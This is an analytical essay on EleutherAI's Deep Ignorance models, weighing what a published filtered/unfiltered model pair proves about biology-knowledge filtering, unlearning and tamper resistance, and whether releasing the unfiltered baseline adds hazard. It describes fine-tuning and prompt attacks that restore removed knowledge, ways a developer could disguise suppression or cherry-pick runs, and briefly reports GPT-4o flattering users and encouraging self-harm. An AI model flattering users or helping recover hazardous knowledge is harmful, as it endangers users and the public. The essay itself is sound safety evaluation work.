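The multiple-choice scores fall from 42.97% to 38.02% and 35.25%, then level off at 35.37%. The last two differ by one question. On the cloze test, the scores for the weak and strong filters also differ by less than one standard error. These results show that some filtering has a clear effect, but they don't show that the strong filter keeps out more of the subject than the weak one.

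The extra-weak filter is the most informative of the three. It removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of annealing documents but eliminated 61% of the baseline's above-chance cloze score. It deletes only documents that the classifier rates as more likely than not to be unwanted, so its large effect suggests that text on the target subject matters more than the general science that the stronger filters also delete. A developer who had trained only a strongly filtered model could not have distinguished the effect of removing text on the target subject from that of removing general science.

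### A reference for unlearning

The card reports the same cloze test score, 24.44%, for the strongly filtered model and for the baseline after circuit breaking with latent adversarial training. The filtered model's training data left out most of the biology, while the other model learned it and recovers it after fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles. Readers who saw only the cloze scores would have no reason to trust one model more than the other.

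The multiple-choice scores are even more misleading. The circuit-breaking model scores 27.42% and the strongly filtered model scores 35.37%, a difference of more than three standard errors. The removed-share formula therefore gives 87% for the circuit-breaking model, which still has the knowledge, and 42% for the filtered model, which mostly lacks it. A researcher who judged unlearning methods by how far they lower this score would choose the circuit-breaking model.

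With a filtered model as the reference, a researcher can aim for the score of a model that hardly saw the material, about 35% on this test. A score well below that is a warning sign that the knowledge may be suppressed rather than missing, just as Kaleem's suppressed models could be detected because they ranked true facts too low. The researcher applies an unlearning method to the baseline and compares the result with the filtered model, first on the target subject and on general tests, then on how fast each relearns.

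The choice of filtered model matters because the strong filter also deleted a great deal of harmless biology, which a good unlearning method would leave in place. The extra-weak model lost less harmless biology but kept more of the target subject. A researcher could check whether an unlearned model resembles any of several filtered models, which is a better test than a single reference score.

### Checking that an attack works

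A baseline can also show that a defense has not been properly tested. O'Brien and colleagues tried several attacks on two small models from Maini and colleagues, one with filtering for harmful text and one without. One attack searched automatically for text that would make the model comply with harmful requests, and another slightly disturbed the network's internal activity. The filtered model resisted both fairly well, but so did the baseline, even after the researchers had tuned the attacks. The result therefore gives little support to filtering, since the attacks may have been too weak for these models. Without the baseline, it would have looked like a success for filtering.

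The same check applies to any new test of knowledge, such as an outsider's virology exam. Someone who has only the filtered model could try the exam on a different open model, but that model would differ in size, training text and exposure to exams, and any of these could explain a better score.

### Measuring how fast a model relearns

Outsiders can fine-tune both models on the same documents in the same order and test them every few hundred steps. The amount of text the treated model needs to reach the baseline's original score shows how hard the filter is to undo. The shape of the treated model's score curve can also help show whether it lacks the knowledge or suppresses it. If it suppresses the knowledge, its score should jump early, before it has read enough to learn the facts anew, whereas a model that lacks the knowledge should improve gradually as it reads.

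Judging whether a model learns "gradually" requires a standard of comparison, however, because some subjects are easier to learn than others. An outside team could teach both models a set of invented facts in similar scientific language and compare their speeds. If the baseline also learned the invented facts faster, it might be better at absorbing biology in general, perhaps because the filter deleted basic material that makes papers easier to understand. The treated model's slowness on the target subject would then come partly from missing background. The filter would still be useful to a developer trying to slow down attackers, but the explanation of why it works would change.

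### Finding damage to other abilities

A filter that deletes one document in twelve could weaken a model in ways its developer did not intend. O'Brien and colleagues compared their models on four general tests. MMLU covers 57 subjects, from law to physics, and PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a situation, and in LAMBADA it predicts the last word of a passage. The researchers found only minor effects from filtering and no apparent net loss outside biology.

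The average of the four tests supports them, but on MMLU all five models filtered in both stages score below the baseline. The two with the strong filter in annealing lost 1.71 and 1.76 points, and the other three lost between 0.10 and 1.01. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the two largest losses are larger than sampling error would usually produce, though the baseline's MMLU score differs by 0.8 points between the card and one of the paper's tables.

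Missing biology can explain only part of the 1.7-point loss. O'Brien and colleagues class four of the 57 subjects as biological, and if every subject counted equally, those four would have to fall by about 24 points on average to account for all of it. Some of the loss is probably in related subjects such as medicine. The loss seems small, and the weaker annealing filter avoided most of it, but a developer would want to know about it before applying the strong filter to a larger model.

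The weakly filtered model in the main results, by contrast, looks better than it should. Its average on the four tests is 1.83 points above the baseline's, almost entirely because of a seven-point lead on LAMBADA. In another of the paper's tables, that lead is only about two points. Fine-tuning the models on multiple-choice questions also raised LAMBADA scores by eight to ten points, so the scores seem to depend on differences in training unrelated to biology. The lead is therefore not good evidence that filtering out virology improves reading.

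The damage from circuit breaking is easier to see. Circuit breaking without latent adversarial training lowered the baseline's HellaSwag score from 55.75% to 50.50% and the strongly filtered model's from 55.90% to 48.03%. Filtering alone changed no model's HellaSwag score by more than one point. Measuring these losses required scores from the same models before circuit breaking.

### Looking inside the models

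Researchers who want to detect hidden knowledge without attacking a model need examples of real ignorance to test their methods on. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) write in *The Geometry of Ignorance* that the ideal reference would be a model trained from scratch on text that provably excludes the concept in question, but they call this "prohibitively expensive and inaccessible". They instead compared a model's response to something it knows with its response to something nobody could know.

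Peleg and colleagues start with a question that names a concept, such as Harry Potter, and a copy of the question without the name. They run both through the model and subtract one internal state from the other, which should leave mainly what the name contributes. Across many questions, these differences should point in similar directions if the model knows the concept and scatter if it doesn't. They tested this on ten instruction-tuned models, with 96 questions about Harry Potter and 100 about authors invented for an earlier benchmark. Their main measures of scatter were higher for the invented authors in all ten models.

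The result is consistent, but the two sets of questions differ in more than whether the model has learned the answers. One set covers a single famous fictional world, the other covers unfamiliar people, and different researchers wrote them for different purposes. It helps that Peleg and colleagues also found a clear separation with Star Wars questions, but the invented authors were still the only example of missing knowledge. A matched pair of models would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could put the same virology question to a model trained on the relevant papers and to one that was not, so any difference in scatter would have to come from the models. The Deep Ignorance models come close to such a pair, and Peleg and colleagues do not cite them.

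Publishing both models could also help explain a puzzling result from Peleg and colleagues, who applied five unlearning methods to three models and then tried to recover the lost knowledge. More scatter in a model's representations was associated with less recovery when the attack used examples in the prompt (a rank correlation of −0.51). For two other attacks, one that searched for a prompt and one that altered internal activity, related measures of scatter were associated with more recovery (0.45 and 0.48). Peleg and colleagues suggest that a dispersed representation gives some attacks more directions to exploit, though they have not tested this. A model that was never taught the knowledge would show how much scatter real ignorance produces, and so whether an unlearned model has less scatter than that or more.

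Deep Ignorance is not quite the reference they describe, because filtering can't guarantee that a subject is absent from the training text. Even the strong filter missed a few unwanted documents in tests, and some relevant facts will have survived. Invented facts, like those in Kaleem's experiment, give more certainty about what a model never read, but the filtered models are larger and the subject filtered out of their training text matters for safety.

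### When another team tests the pair

O'Brien and colleagues' tests of Maini and colleagues' models are the best example of what a second team can do with access to both models. Maini and colleagues had found that filtering out harmful text sometimes made a safety-trained model less resistant to certain prompts, and they suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behavior to avoid it. But O'Brien and colleagues had found that filtering produced a durable safeguard in biology, so they used the earlier pair of models to find out why the results differed.

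Researchers fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models for five passes through 3,900 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, then tested each model on 250 new requests. They repeated this on copies of both models with other defenses added. On average, the filtered versions were only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered ones, and substantially more vulnerable to worked examples in the prompt.

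Among the added defenses, circuit breaking was effective, with or without latent adversarial training. O'Brien and colleagues found it less effective to train the models to comply with harmful requests but give wrong instructions. Without an untreated model as a baseline, it would have been hard to separate the effects of the filter from those of the later defenses.

This experiment narrowed Maini and colleagues' explanation. Exposure to harmful text may help a model learn to refuse, but that doesn't mean a model needs training on text about dangerous biology to be safe. O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between facts and tendencies is still a hypothesis. Even so, an advocate of filtering had used another team's models to find a limit on what filtering can do, and supporters of publishing both models hope for results like this.

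O'Brien describes a later experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), in which he took part. The team tried to remove almost all discussion of AI from the pretraining text of a seven-billion-parameter model, to see whether the model would behave better. Filtering led to a modest improvement in a simple test. Adding synthetic text that portrayed AI positively helped far more, and the team did not make filtering a central recommendation. As in the tests of Maini and colleagues' models, the target was a tendency rather than a body of facts, and filtering did rather little.

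Neither project tests the main claim of Deep Ignorance, that filtered models withstand 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biology. The evidence for that claim comes from the team that built the models. O'Brien and colleagues' collection page lists 407 downloads for the baseline, 161 for the strongly filtered model and 94 for the weakly filtered one, but downloads don't show that anyone attacked the models or compared them. An outside team could add the most by changing the original attack. It could assemble its own biology texts instead of using the forget papers, tune the attack on the baseline until it clearly worked, and report both the best and the average run against each filtered model.

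## The case that a published pair proves less than it seems

Even if every score in the Deep Ignorance suite is accurate, the scores may not show that filtering left the models without the knowledge. The filtered models answer fewer biology questions correctly than the baseline, but two training runs can differ for reasons other than a filter. A lower score on one test is also weak evidence about knowledge that the test doesn't cover.

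### One training run for each recipe

The suite appears to contain only one training run per recipe. In O'Brien and colleagues' results, each filter combination appears once, and the error bars come from repeating attacks on the same models, not from repeating the training. Nobody knows how much two of these models would differ if both were trained on the same unfiltered text.

On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, the baseline scores 47.08% and the weakly filtered model scores 54.05%. Removing virology should not make a model better at finishing ordinary passages, and with about 5,000 passages, sampling error would usually account for a difference of only a point or so. Yet this 7.0-point gap is nearly as large as the 7.6-point drop in the multiple-choice biology score under the strong filter. Perhaps part of that drop also has causes unrelated to biology.

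However, LAMBADA scores change unusually easily in these models. EleutherAI reports that annealing lowered the baseline's score from 63.03% to 47.08% and the strongly filtered model's from 60.82% to 47.29%. Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, which has nothing to do with reading skill, raised the baseline's score by 4.8 points. Two of the other general tests are much steadier. All five models filtered in both stages score within half a point of the baseline on HellaSwag and within two points on PIQA.

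The two models with the highest LAMBADA scores, 54.05% and 51.81%, both had the weak filter in annealing. The baseline and the other three filtered models score between 46.85% and 48.86%. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents that the weak filter removed from the annealing data, so the higher scores may come from the replacements rather than from chance.

Two of their tables give different scores for the baseline, which complicates this explanation. In the table on multiple-choice training, the baseline scores 51.87% on LAMBADA, and its other four scores also differ from those in the other table, by 0.1 to 0.8 points. The weakly filtered model's five scores differ by less than a quarter of a point. O'Brien and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. They may have tested another checkpoint of the baseline, or even a second training run. If it was a second run, it would be the only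 direct evidence of run-to-run variation in the suite, and it would support the biology result, because the two baselines' multiple-choice biology scores differ by just 0.6 points. Anyone can download the public baseline and see which set of scores it reproduces.

The biology scores are more consistent than the LAMBADA scores. The four models with a strong or weak filter in each stage have different recipes, but all score between 33.99% and 36.75% on the multiple-choice subset and between 24.44% and 26.77% on the cloze subset. The baseline scores 6.2 points above the highest of them on multiple choice and 9.6 points on cloze, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But every comparison in the suite uses the same unfiltered pretraining run, and if that run happened to learn an unusual amount of biology, all the filters would look more effective than they are.

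### What happens when researchers repeat a run

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine training runs at each of five model sizes to the Pythia suite, giving ten runs per size. Each run started from different weights and used the same text in a different order. Accuracy was generally consistent across the ten runs, except for two runs at the largest size, 410 million parameters. Their accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average, and both had sudden spikes in training error.

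Two bad runs out of ten at one size are enough to make relying on a single baseline uncomfortable. Van der Wal and colleagues also found that simple statistics of a model's weights can show early signs of instability, and outsiders could look for the same signs in the baseline's 101 pretraining checkpoints. The Deep Ignorance models share the Pythia design but are 17 times larger than the largest models in that study, so they may vary differently between runs.

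Runs with the same score often give different answers. On two science tests, Cohen's kappa between runs was about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is a problem when comparing the pair question by question. If the baseline answers a question about viral vectors correctly and the filtered model doesn't, the filter may not be the reason, because a second unfiltered model might have missed it too.

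In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models on 210 billion tokens, changing only the random starting weights. Each model had seven billion parameters, almost the same size as the Deep Ignorance models. The final scores had a standard deviation of 0.12 points on HellaSwag, 0.39 on PIQA and 0.87 on ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,165 science questions that is close in length to the two WMDP-Bio subsets. If biology scores varied as much as ARC-Challenge scores, two runs of one recipe would usually score within 2.4 points of each other. The strong filter's effect of 7.6 points would be far outside that range.

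Their estimates of run-to-run variation are probably too low for a filtering experiment, because all ten models read the same text in the same order, which a filtered model and its baseline can't do. They also did not test LAMBADA. Still, the variation would have to be several times larger than they found to explain the biology results.

Madaan and colleagues also give a reason to trust the cloze format more for models of this size. On MMLU, the standard deviation was 0.12 points for cloze questions and 0.49 for multiple choice, although their models were still close to guessing on multiple choice. In a separate run with a larger model, skill at multiple choice appeared suddenly at around 800 billion tokens. A matched pair could therefore differ because only one model had made that jump. This doesn't explain the Deep Ignorance results, since the baseline and all five models filtered in both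 stages score between 43% and 45% on MMLU.

Fine-tuning can be less predictable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning recipe with different random seeds, changing only the starting values of the added matrices and the order of the data, and found that the variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the sampling error that papers usually quote. Madaan and colleagues generally found the reverse for pretraining, so a developer can't safely borrow an estimate from someone else's models. The tamper-resistance results also come from fine-tuning, and O'Brien and colleagues ran each of their two methods only twice per model.

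### How many runs would be enough

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect and on how much runs vary. Let s be the standard deviation of scores between runs of one recipe, and d the true difference between the two recipes. To have an 80% chance of detecting d at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about

15.7 × s² / d²

runs of each recipe. The table applies this to four differences from the model card, rounding up to whole runs.

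| Difference to detect | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.90 points (strong filter, cloze) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 7.60 points (strong filter, multiple choice) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 1.71 points (strong filter's loss on MMLU) | 2 | 6 | 22 | 86 |
| 1.30 points (strong versus weak filter, cloze) | 3 | 10 | 38 | 149 |

A single run is enough only if the developer already knows s. Estimating s requires at least two runs of the same recipe, and an estimate from two runs is very rough. The formula also treats the questions as fixed, so it leaves out the sampling error from writing a new test on the same subject.

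One run per recipe is probably enough to show that the strong filter works, but not to show whether it beats the weak one or whether filtering lowers general knowledge scores by a point or two. A claim that filtering does no harm elsewhere therefore needs more runs than a claim that it removes biology knowledge.

Repeating everything would be expensive, but a second baseline would be the most useful addition, because every comparison depends on the existing one. The released models took the equivalent of about 4.4 full training runs, if models with the same pretraining filter shared a pretraining run. Dividing the $476,000 computing contract by 4.4 gives at most about $110,000 per run. Repeating only the annealing stage would cost about $10,000 and would show how much of the LAMBADA difference comes from chance in that stage.

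### A filter and a test from the same papers

The blocklist's terms came from the forget papers, which include sources for WMDP-Bio's questions, so the filter removes documents that share vocabulary with those sources. A low score after filtering shows that the model lacks the kind of knowledge WMDP-Bio covers. It is weaker evidence that the model lacks dangerous knowledge described in other terms, such as practical laboratory advice that never names a virus.

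O'Brien and colleagues also used these papers to train the classifier, attack the models and write the open-book questions. Even the later attack with removed text used documents chosen by that classifier. These experiments are useful for testing one definition of the subject, but they can't show whether that definition left something out.

O'Brien and colleagues say that deciding exactly what a model should not know is a hard problem, and that they set it aside by using an existing benchmark as their target. That was reasonable for a first experiment, because they would have learned very little from filtering out one subject and testing the model on another.

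The blocklist's 98% catch rate is some evidence that the filter works on papers that weren't used to build it, because the test sets excluded the papers its terms came from. But the papers in those sets came from the same collection, and many of the other examples were rewritten versions of them. A cleaner check would compare WMDP-Bio questions based on papers that contributed to the blocklist with those based on papers that did not. Outsiders can't make this comparison yet, because Li and colleagues have not published which paper each question came from.

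Researchers can instead test the pair on questions from other authors. MMLU includes virology and medical genetics, which O'Brien and colleagues left out of their test of harmless biology because these subjects overlap with WMDP-Bio. That overlap makes them useful here. If the filtered models also fall well behind the baseline on MMLU's virology questions, the filter has removed more than the knowledge needed for one benchmark. A biosecurity group could also write a private test without looking at the blocklist. The group would need the baseline to show that its new questions were answerable.

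### A baseline that knew little

O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the baseline passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, and on the corrected subsets it scores only 43% on multiple choice and 36% on cloze. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest from four options. Its expected score is then k + 0.25(1 − k), so

k = (score − 0.25) / 0.75.

By this rough measure, the baseline answered 24% of the multiple-choice questions and 15% of the cloze questions correctly without guessing. Tulu-3 8B, an open model of similar size that O'Brien and colleagues also tested, scored 61.41% and 49.81%, which correspond to 49% and 33% on the same measure.

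The filter therefore had little knowledge to remove. This baseline could not supply the facts needed for most of the questions, so the comparison does not show whether filtering would keep those facts out of a model able to learn them. Those facts may be harder or appear in fewer documents. A stronger model might also learn more from the relevant text that the filter missed, though this depends partly on how filtering works in larger models.

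A weak baseline also makes the estimate less precise. The removed share on the cloze test has a wide range because the baseline scored only 11 points above chance. If the baseline had scored as high as Tulu-3 and the strongly filtered model had still scored 24.44%, that range would be less than half as wide.

None of this makes the measured effect spurious. A baseline that knows little tends to hide an effect, and O'Brien and colleagues still found a clear one. The baseline's weakness also has a safety benefit because their models, as they point out, are less capable than open ones already available. A developer who publishes a stronger baseline gets better evidence but loses some of that benefit.

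### Attacks that fall short

The fine-tuning attacks set only a lower limit on what an attacker could recover, and O'Brien and colleagues call 10,000 steps "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. For comparison, the documents that the extra-weak filter deleted, most of them probably about the target subject, contained about 5.7 billion tokens if they were of average length.

The main attack used about 5% of that amount, and half of its text was repetition. The comparison is crude, because the papers were probably richer in relevant facts than most of the removed web pages. Even so, the attack replaced much less than the models had missed.

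The attacks could also have been stronger. In their experiments with false biology documents, O'Brien and colleagues found that raising the learning rate gradually at the start made fine-tuning more stable and slightly more effective. An attacker with more time would try many such changes, so the failure of an attack with one set of choices is only weak evidence that an attack with the best set would fail.

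This objection applies to every safety measure that researchers test by attacking it, including those tested without a second model. A developer can answer it by reporting the number of training steps, the amount and source of the text, and the methods tried, and by limiting the claim to those attacks. It would be unjustified to say that the model can't relearn virology, but the developer can say that it stayed well below the baseline after these attacks. Others can check that claim and replace it if they find a better attack.

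### Trusting that the models match

Outsiders who download a pair can measure the difference between the models exactly, but they rely on the developer's account of what caused it. EleutherAI says its training setups were identical and supports this with code, training text and checkpoints. A company with a product to defend might publish less and have more reason to make the comparison look favorable.

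| What a developer might do | Effect on the comparison | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Add text on the subject to the baseline's training data | Raises the baseline's score | The full training text for both models |
| Train several pairs and publish the one with the widest gap | Exaggerates the effect | Random seeds fixed in advance, or an independent repeat |
| Give the treated model less training | Lowers all its scores | General tests and training records |
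| Suppress the subject after training and call the result filtered | Lowers the treated model's score | Intermediate checkpoints, and fine-tuning on unrelated text |

Publishing only the best of several pairs could considerably exaggerate the treatment's effect. If scores from repeated runs of one recipe have a standard deviation of two points, the gap between a single baseline and a single treated model has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. A developer who trained five pairs and published the one with the widest gap would exaggerate the effect by 3.3 points on average, without falsifying any score. Publishing the code and text for that pair would not reveal the other four.

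Passing off suppression as filtering would be even more effective, because circuit breaking with latent adversarial training lowers the baseline's multiple-choice score by 15.6 points, about twice as much as the strong filter does. But this deception would be fairly easy to catch. Circuit breaking adds small changes at a few layers, so most of the model's weights would still match the baseline's, whereas two models trained separately on different text should differ throughout. A developer could disguise the similarity with more training, but ordinary fine-tuning tends to undo circuit breaking and bring the knowledge back.

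Intermediate checkpoints make fraud harder because the developer has to account for the whole of training. If the filtered model never learned the subject, its biology score should stay low throughout. If it learned the subject and lost it near the end, the score would rise and then fall. The developer could withhold the checkpoints that show this, so checkpoints published on a regular schedule fixed before training begins are stronger evidence than a selection made afterwards.

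Detecting extra text in the baseline requires knowing what the model was trained on and when. Van der Wal and colleagues released the processed, shuffled text for each of their runs, which lets others reconstruct the training batches. A developer of a matched pair could do the same for both models. It could also replace each removed document with harmless text of equal length, so that the rest of the text stayed in the same position. This would make the batches easier to compare and remove one source of chance differences.

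An outsider who had the data order, the code and the optimizer states could also rerun part of the training. They would start from one checkpoint, train on the text that supposedly came next, and check whether the result was close to the following checkpoint. If the 101 pretraining checkpoints are evenly spaced, each interval covers about 1% of pretraining, or roughly 140 hours on a single H100 chip. The result would not match exactly, because small rounding differences between machines build up during training. The outsider would therefore first need to measure how much reruns on the same data differ.

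Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) describe "proof of training data," a protocol that lets a developer convince an outsider which data produced a set of weights. One of their methods relies on models temporarily predicting text better after training on it. The outsider tests whether a checkpoint is unusually good at predicting the batches that supposedly came just before it. In another method, the developer commits to the random seed before training, which would make it harder to try several seeds and publish the most favorable result.

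Showing that a document was never in the training data is harder than showing that one was. The main attack used 305 million tokens, which is less than 0.06% of a full training run, so an outsider who checked only a few intervals could easily miss an addition of that size. Checking more intervals raises the chance of finding it but takes more computation. For the Deep Ignorance suite, outsiders also can't directly inspect the documents the filters removed, because those documents are withheld. They can look for target documents in the published training text and rerun similar filters on the original public web collection.

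There is little reason to suspect O'Brien and colleagues of manipulating their comparison, since they published several results that count against filtering. Other developers could not expect the same trust, particularly if they published two sets of weights without saying how they made them.

### O'Brien's later view

In autumn 2026, Kyle O'Brien, the paper's first author, wrote that he was somewhat worried it had painted "a too rosy picture" of data filtering. He did not withdraw any of its results, but he regretted that the paper had emphasized what filtering could achieve instead of stressing that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models. Attackers can still fine-tune such a model on relevant documents or put the documents in its prompt. He also worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution.

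O'Brien also revised the paper's argument that a model adds little when a person could find the same documents with a search tool. He now considers it a failure to look beyond the chatbots of summer 2025. By autumn 2026, AI agents that automated his experiments were helping him a great deal, even though he knew how to program. By analogy, a capable model might give an attacker much more than the documents alone. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a while and then fail as models improve, and he wants open-weight developers to invest in more tamper-resistant methods immediately.

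Nearly all of this criticism concerns filtering as a defense. Better agents don't change why the Deep Ignorance models score differently on biology questions, and the comparison with the baseline is still good evidence that filtering reduced what they learned. Some of the evidence for his criticism came from the open-book test on these models.

His argument limits what a developer should infer from a matched pair. WMDP-Bio tests what a model remembers. As models get better at working from documents, their memory becomes a poorer guide to what people can do with them. Two highly capable agents could score very differently on a closed-book test and still give an attacker with a search tool about the same help.

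## The case against publishing the unmitigated model

Publishing both models may be a mistake even if comparing them proves that the treated model lacks the unwanted knowledge. The baseline, which the safety measure was meant to replace, still has that knowledge, and nothing stops people from using it. If the treated model is less useful for causing harm, a misuser who can download both will take the baseline.

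### No way to recall it

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier one. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

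Hosting sites can take a model down, which is a significant barrier to many casual misusers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Determined misusers can still find a copy that someone has stored or uploaded elsewhere. Deleting the Deep Ignorance baseline from Hugging Face would not delete the copies people have already downloaded.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never recall them. A developer who is unsure about a baseline therefore loses less by waiting than by publishing too early. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns against treating the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far as evidence that open models are safe.

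Publishing the baseline also removes the advantage that makes filtering attractive for open models. Tse and colleagues call measures taken before training "uniquely durable" because nobody downstream can reactivate a capability the model never learned. If the baseline is available, anyone who wants that capability can use it instead of the filtered model.

### What the second model adds

Suppose that a single number measures how much a model helps someone cause harm. Let B be the capability a misuser gets from the baseline, T the capability they get from the treated model after tampering with it, and O the capability they get from the best model that is already open. A misuser will use whichever available model is best. If the developer publishes only the treated model, the misuser has the larger of T and O. If the developer publishes both, the misuser has the largest of the three. The difference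 is the marginal hazard of publishing the baseline:

marginal hazard = B − max(T, O), or zero if that is negative.

If the developer released only the baseline, the misuser would have the larger of B and O. If it released only the treated model, the misuser would have the larger of T and O. As long as B is at least as large as T, the safety measure therefore reduces what the misuser has by B − max(T, O), or by zero if that is negative. This reduction equals the marginal hazard of the baseline, so a developer who publishes both models shows that the treatment works but loses the protection it provides.

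The table works this out with invented figures on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Case | B | T | O | Effect of treatment (B − T) | Hazard added, or protection lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak research baseline | 30 | 15 | 60 | 15 | 0 |
| Frontier baseline, effective treatment | 80 | 45 | 60 | 35 | 20 |
| Frontier baseline, weak treatment | 80 | 70 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Frontier baseline, failed treatment | 80 | 80 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

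Publishing the weak research baseline is harmless because anyone who would misuse it already has something twice as capable. For the same reason, the safety treatment doesn't protect anyone yet. The treatment is useful because developers learn from it and might later apply those lessons to a stronger model.

Publishing the frontier baseline would make it the most capable model anyone could download. It would raise what a misuser can do from 60, the level of the best open model, to 80, which is a hazard of 20 points. The treatment has a larger effect, 35 points, because it lowers the model to 45. The last 15 points of that reduction make no difference to a misuser, who can already use the open model at 60. If the treated model stayed above the open ones, every point of effect that the pair demonstrated would also be a point of added hazard.

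When a safety treatment fails, publishing the baseline adds no risk, because the baseline is no more dangerous than the treated model the developer has already released. This could distort the public evidence. If developers published baselines only when it was safe, most published pairs would come from weak models or failed filters, and outsiders would rarely see a pair in which filtering had worked on a model strong enough to be dangerous without it.

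Publishing the unmitigated model may also become riskier as models grow. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them widens with scale. That evidence concerns safeguards removed after training, but if filtering follows the same pattern, the baselines for larger models will be both the most informative and the most hazardous.

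### More than one kind of capability

A baseline model can help a misuser even if its average score is lower than the best open model's. Suppose a plan requires recalling obscure facts and solving practical problems. The baseline scores 70 on recall and 20 on problem-solving, while the best open model scores 50 and 60. The baseline's average is lower, 45 against 55, but a misuser can use the baseline for recall and the open model for problem-solving, gaining 20 points on recall over the open model alone. The comparison with open models therefore has to cover each ability separately.

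Harm also doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to capability. A five-point gain that lets a misuser complete a necessary stage of the work may matter far more than a twenty-point gain that doesn't. A developer could use the formula to see whether a baseline adds capability, but estimating the resulting harm would require a separate study of how people might use the baseline.

### What attackers can afford

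T depends on how much effort an attacker makes. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most hope to make the process onerous. In the invented frontier case, an attacker with no suitable data might get 45 from the treated model, while one with an expertly chosen dataset might get 78. The baseline would give the first attacker 20 extra points and the second only 2, so publishing it mainly helps people who could not have done the retraining themselves.

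In their summary, O'Brien and colleagues write that they don't expect filtering to survive fine-tuning on an arbitrary amount of good data, but hope it is resistant enough to stop "data-scarce actors". They estimate that assembling such data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require significant expert input. Someone who downloads the baseline to misuse it avoids that expense and effort, which helps them even if the treated model would eventually have reached the same score.

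If someone were bound to strip the treated model's safeguards and publish the result, withholding the baseline would only delay misuse. Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and note that one capable team can do this for everyone else. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The delay could still be worthwhile, because restoring missing knowledge takes much more material than removing a refusal, and a team that had paid for it might not share the result.

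The formula also requires equal tampering effort on every model. Someone seeking to misuse a model can fine-tune the baseline and the best open model too, so a fair estimate of B or O is that model's score after tampering. Tse and colleagues recommend judging any open-weight release by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it, rather than by how the model behaves as released.

Having both models might also make the treatment itself easier to undo, but O'Brien and colleagues report no experiment that tests this.

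### How O'Brien and colleagues justified their release

In a short statement of risks, O'Brien and colleagues write that their project deals only with proxy knowledge, uses existing datasets and benchmarks or material derived from them, and introduces no new attacks. They add that the released models are weaker than comparable open ones, and that they withheld the filtered-out documents "in an abundance of caution". The statement covers the whole suite and doesn't discuss the baseline separately.

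Their comparison with six other open models of roughly similar size supports the claim of weakness. It uses scores on the two corrected versions of WMDP-Bio.

| Model | Multiple choice (868 questions) | Cloze (1,076 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Ignorance baseline | 43.20% | 36.34% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 52.42% | 36.15% |
| Gemma-3 4B Instruct | 53.69% | 38.10% |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 56.45% | 45.35% |
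| OLMo-2 7B | 58.29% | 42.94% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 61.41% | 49.81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 64.63% | 46.28% |

The baseline scores 9 to 21 points below the other models on multiple choice. On the cloze test, it differs only slightly from the two Gemma models, and sampling error could account for the differences.

This doesn't undermine the case for release, because the formula compares the baseline with the best open model, not with all of them. Tulu-3 beats the baseline by 18 points on one test and 13 on the other. The table also leaves out the much larger open models available in August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, which would presumably raise O further. The baseline isn't unusual in lacking a safeguard, since the plain OLMo-2 7B also lacks instruction tuning. O'Brien and colleagues did leave a gap in the comparison by testing the other models only as released, without the fine-tuning they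 applied to their own. But a model that starts well ahead would fall behind only if it responded much worse to the same training.

The argument from proxy knowledge is weaker. It applies to the benchmark and to the papers used in the attacks, which Li and colleagues chose because they were fairly harmless. But the baseline learned from hundreds of millions of ordinary web pages and scientific papers that nobody had screened for biological hazards, so it could have picked up any dangerous facts they contained. A better defense is that other open models trained on similar text have probably learned as much or more.

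Under the formula, publishing this baseline therefore gave misusers no new capability. The filtered models also protect no one at present, because anyone who wants the biology missing from them can download Llama or Tulu-3. A developer with a baseline more capable than the best open model could not defend publishing it on the same grounds.

### What withholding the removed documents achieves

O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents that the strong filter removed, about 35 million from pretraining and 8 million from annealing.

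Anyone with some skill could recover most of this material. O'Brien and colleagues published the unfiltered training text and their filtering code. Someone without the full blocklist could build a similar one from the forget papers, which researchers can apply to access. The keyword search alone takes very little compute. Running the full filter with the classifier took O'Brien and colleagues about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, but an attacker could search a much smaller part of the text.

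Withholding the documents makes an attacker do some extra work, but doesn't stop them from getting the text. In this case it probably prevents very little, since the forget papers worked better for restoring the knowledge than the removed documents that the classifier rated most suspicious.

Withholding the removed documents also makes the pair harder for outsiders to check. Someone with both the complete and the filtered text could find the removed documents by comparing the two, so a developer who withholds those documents must also withhold the treated model's exact training text. Outsiders can then verify the baseline's training data more easily than the filtered model's.

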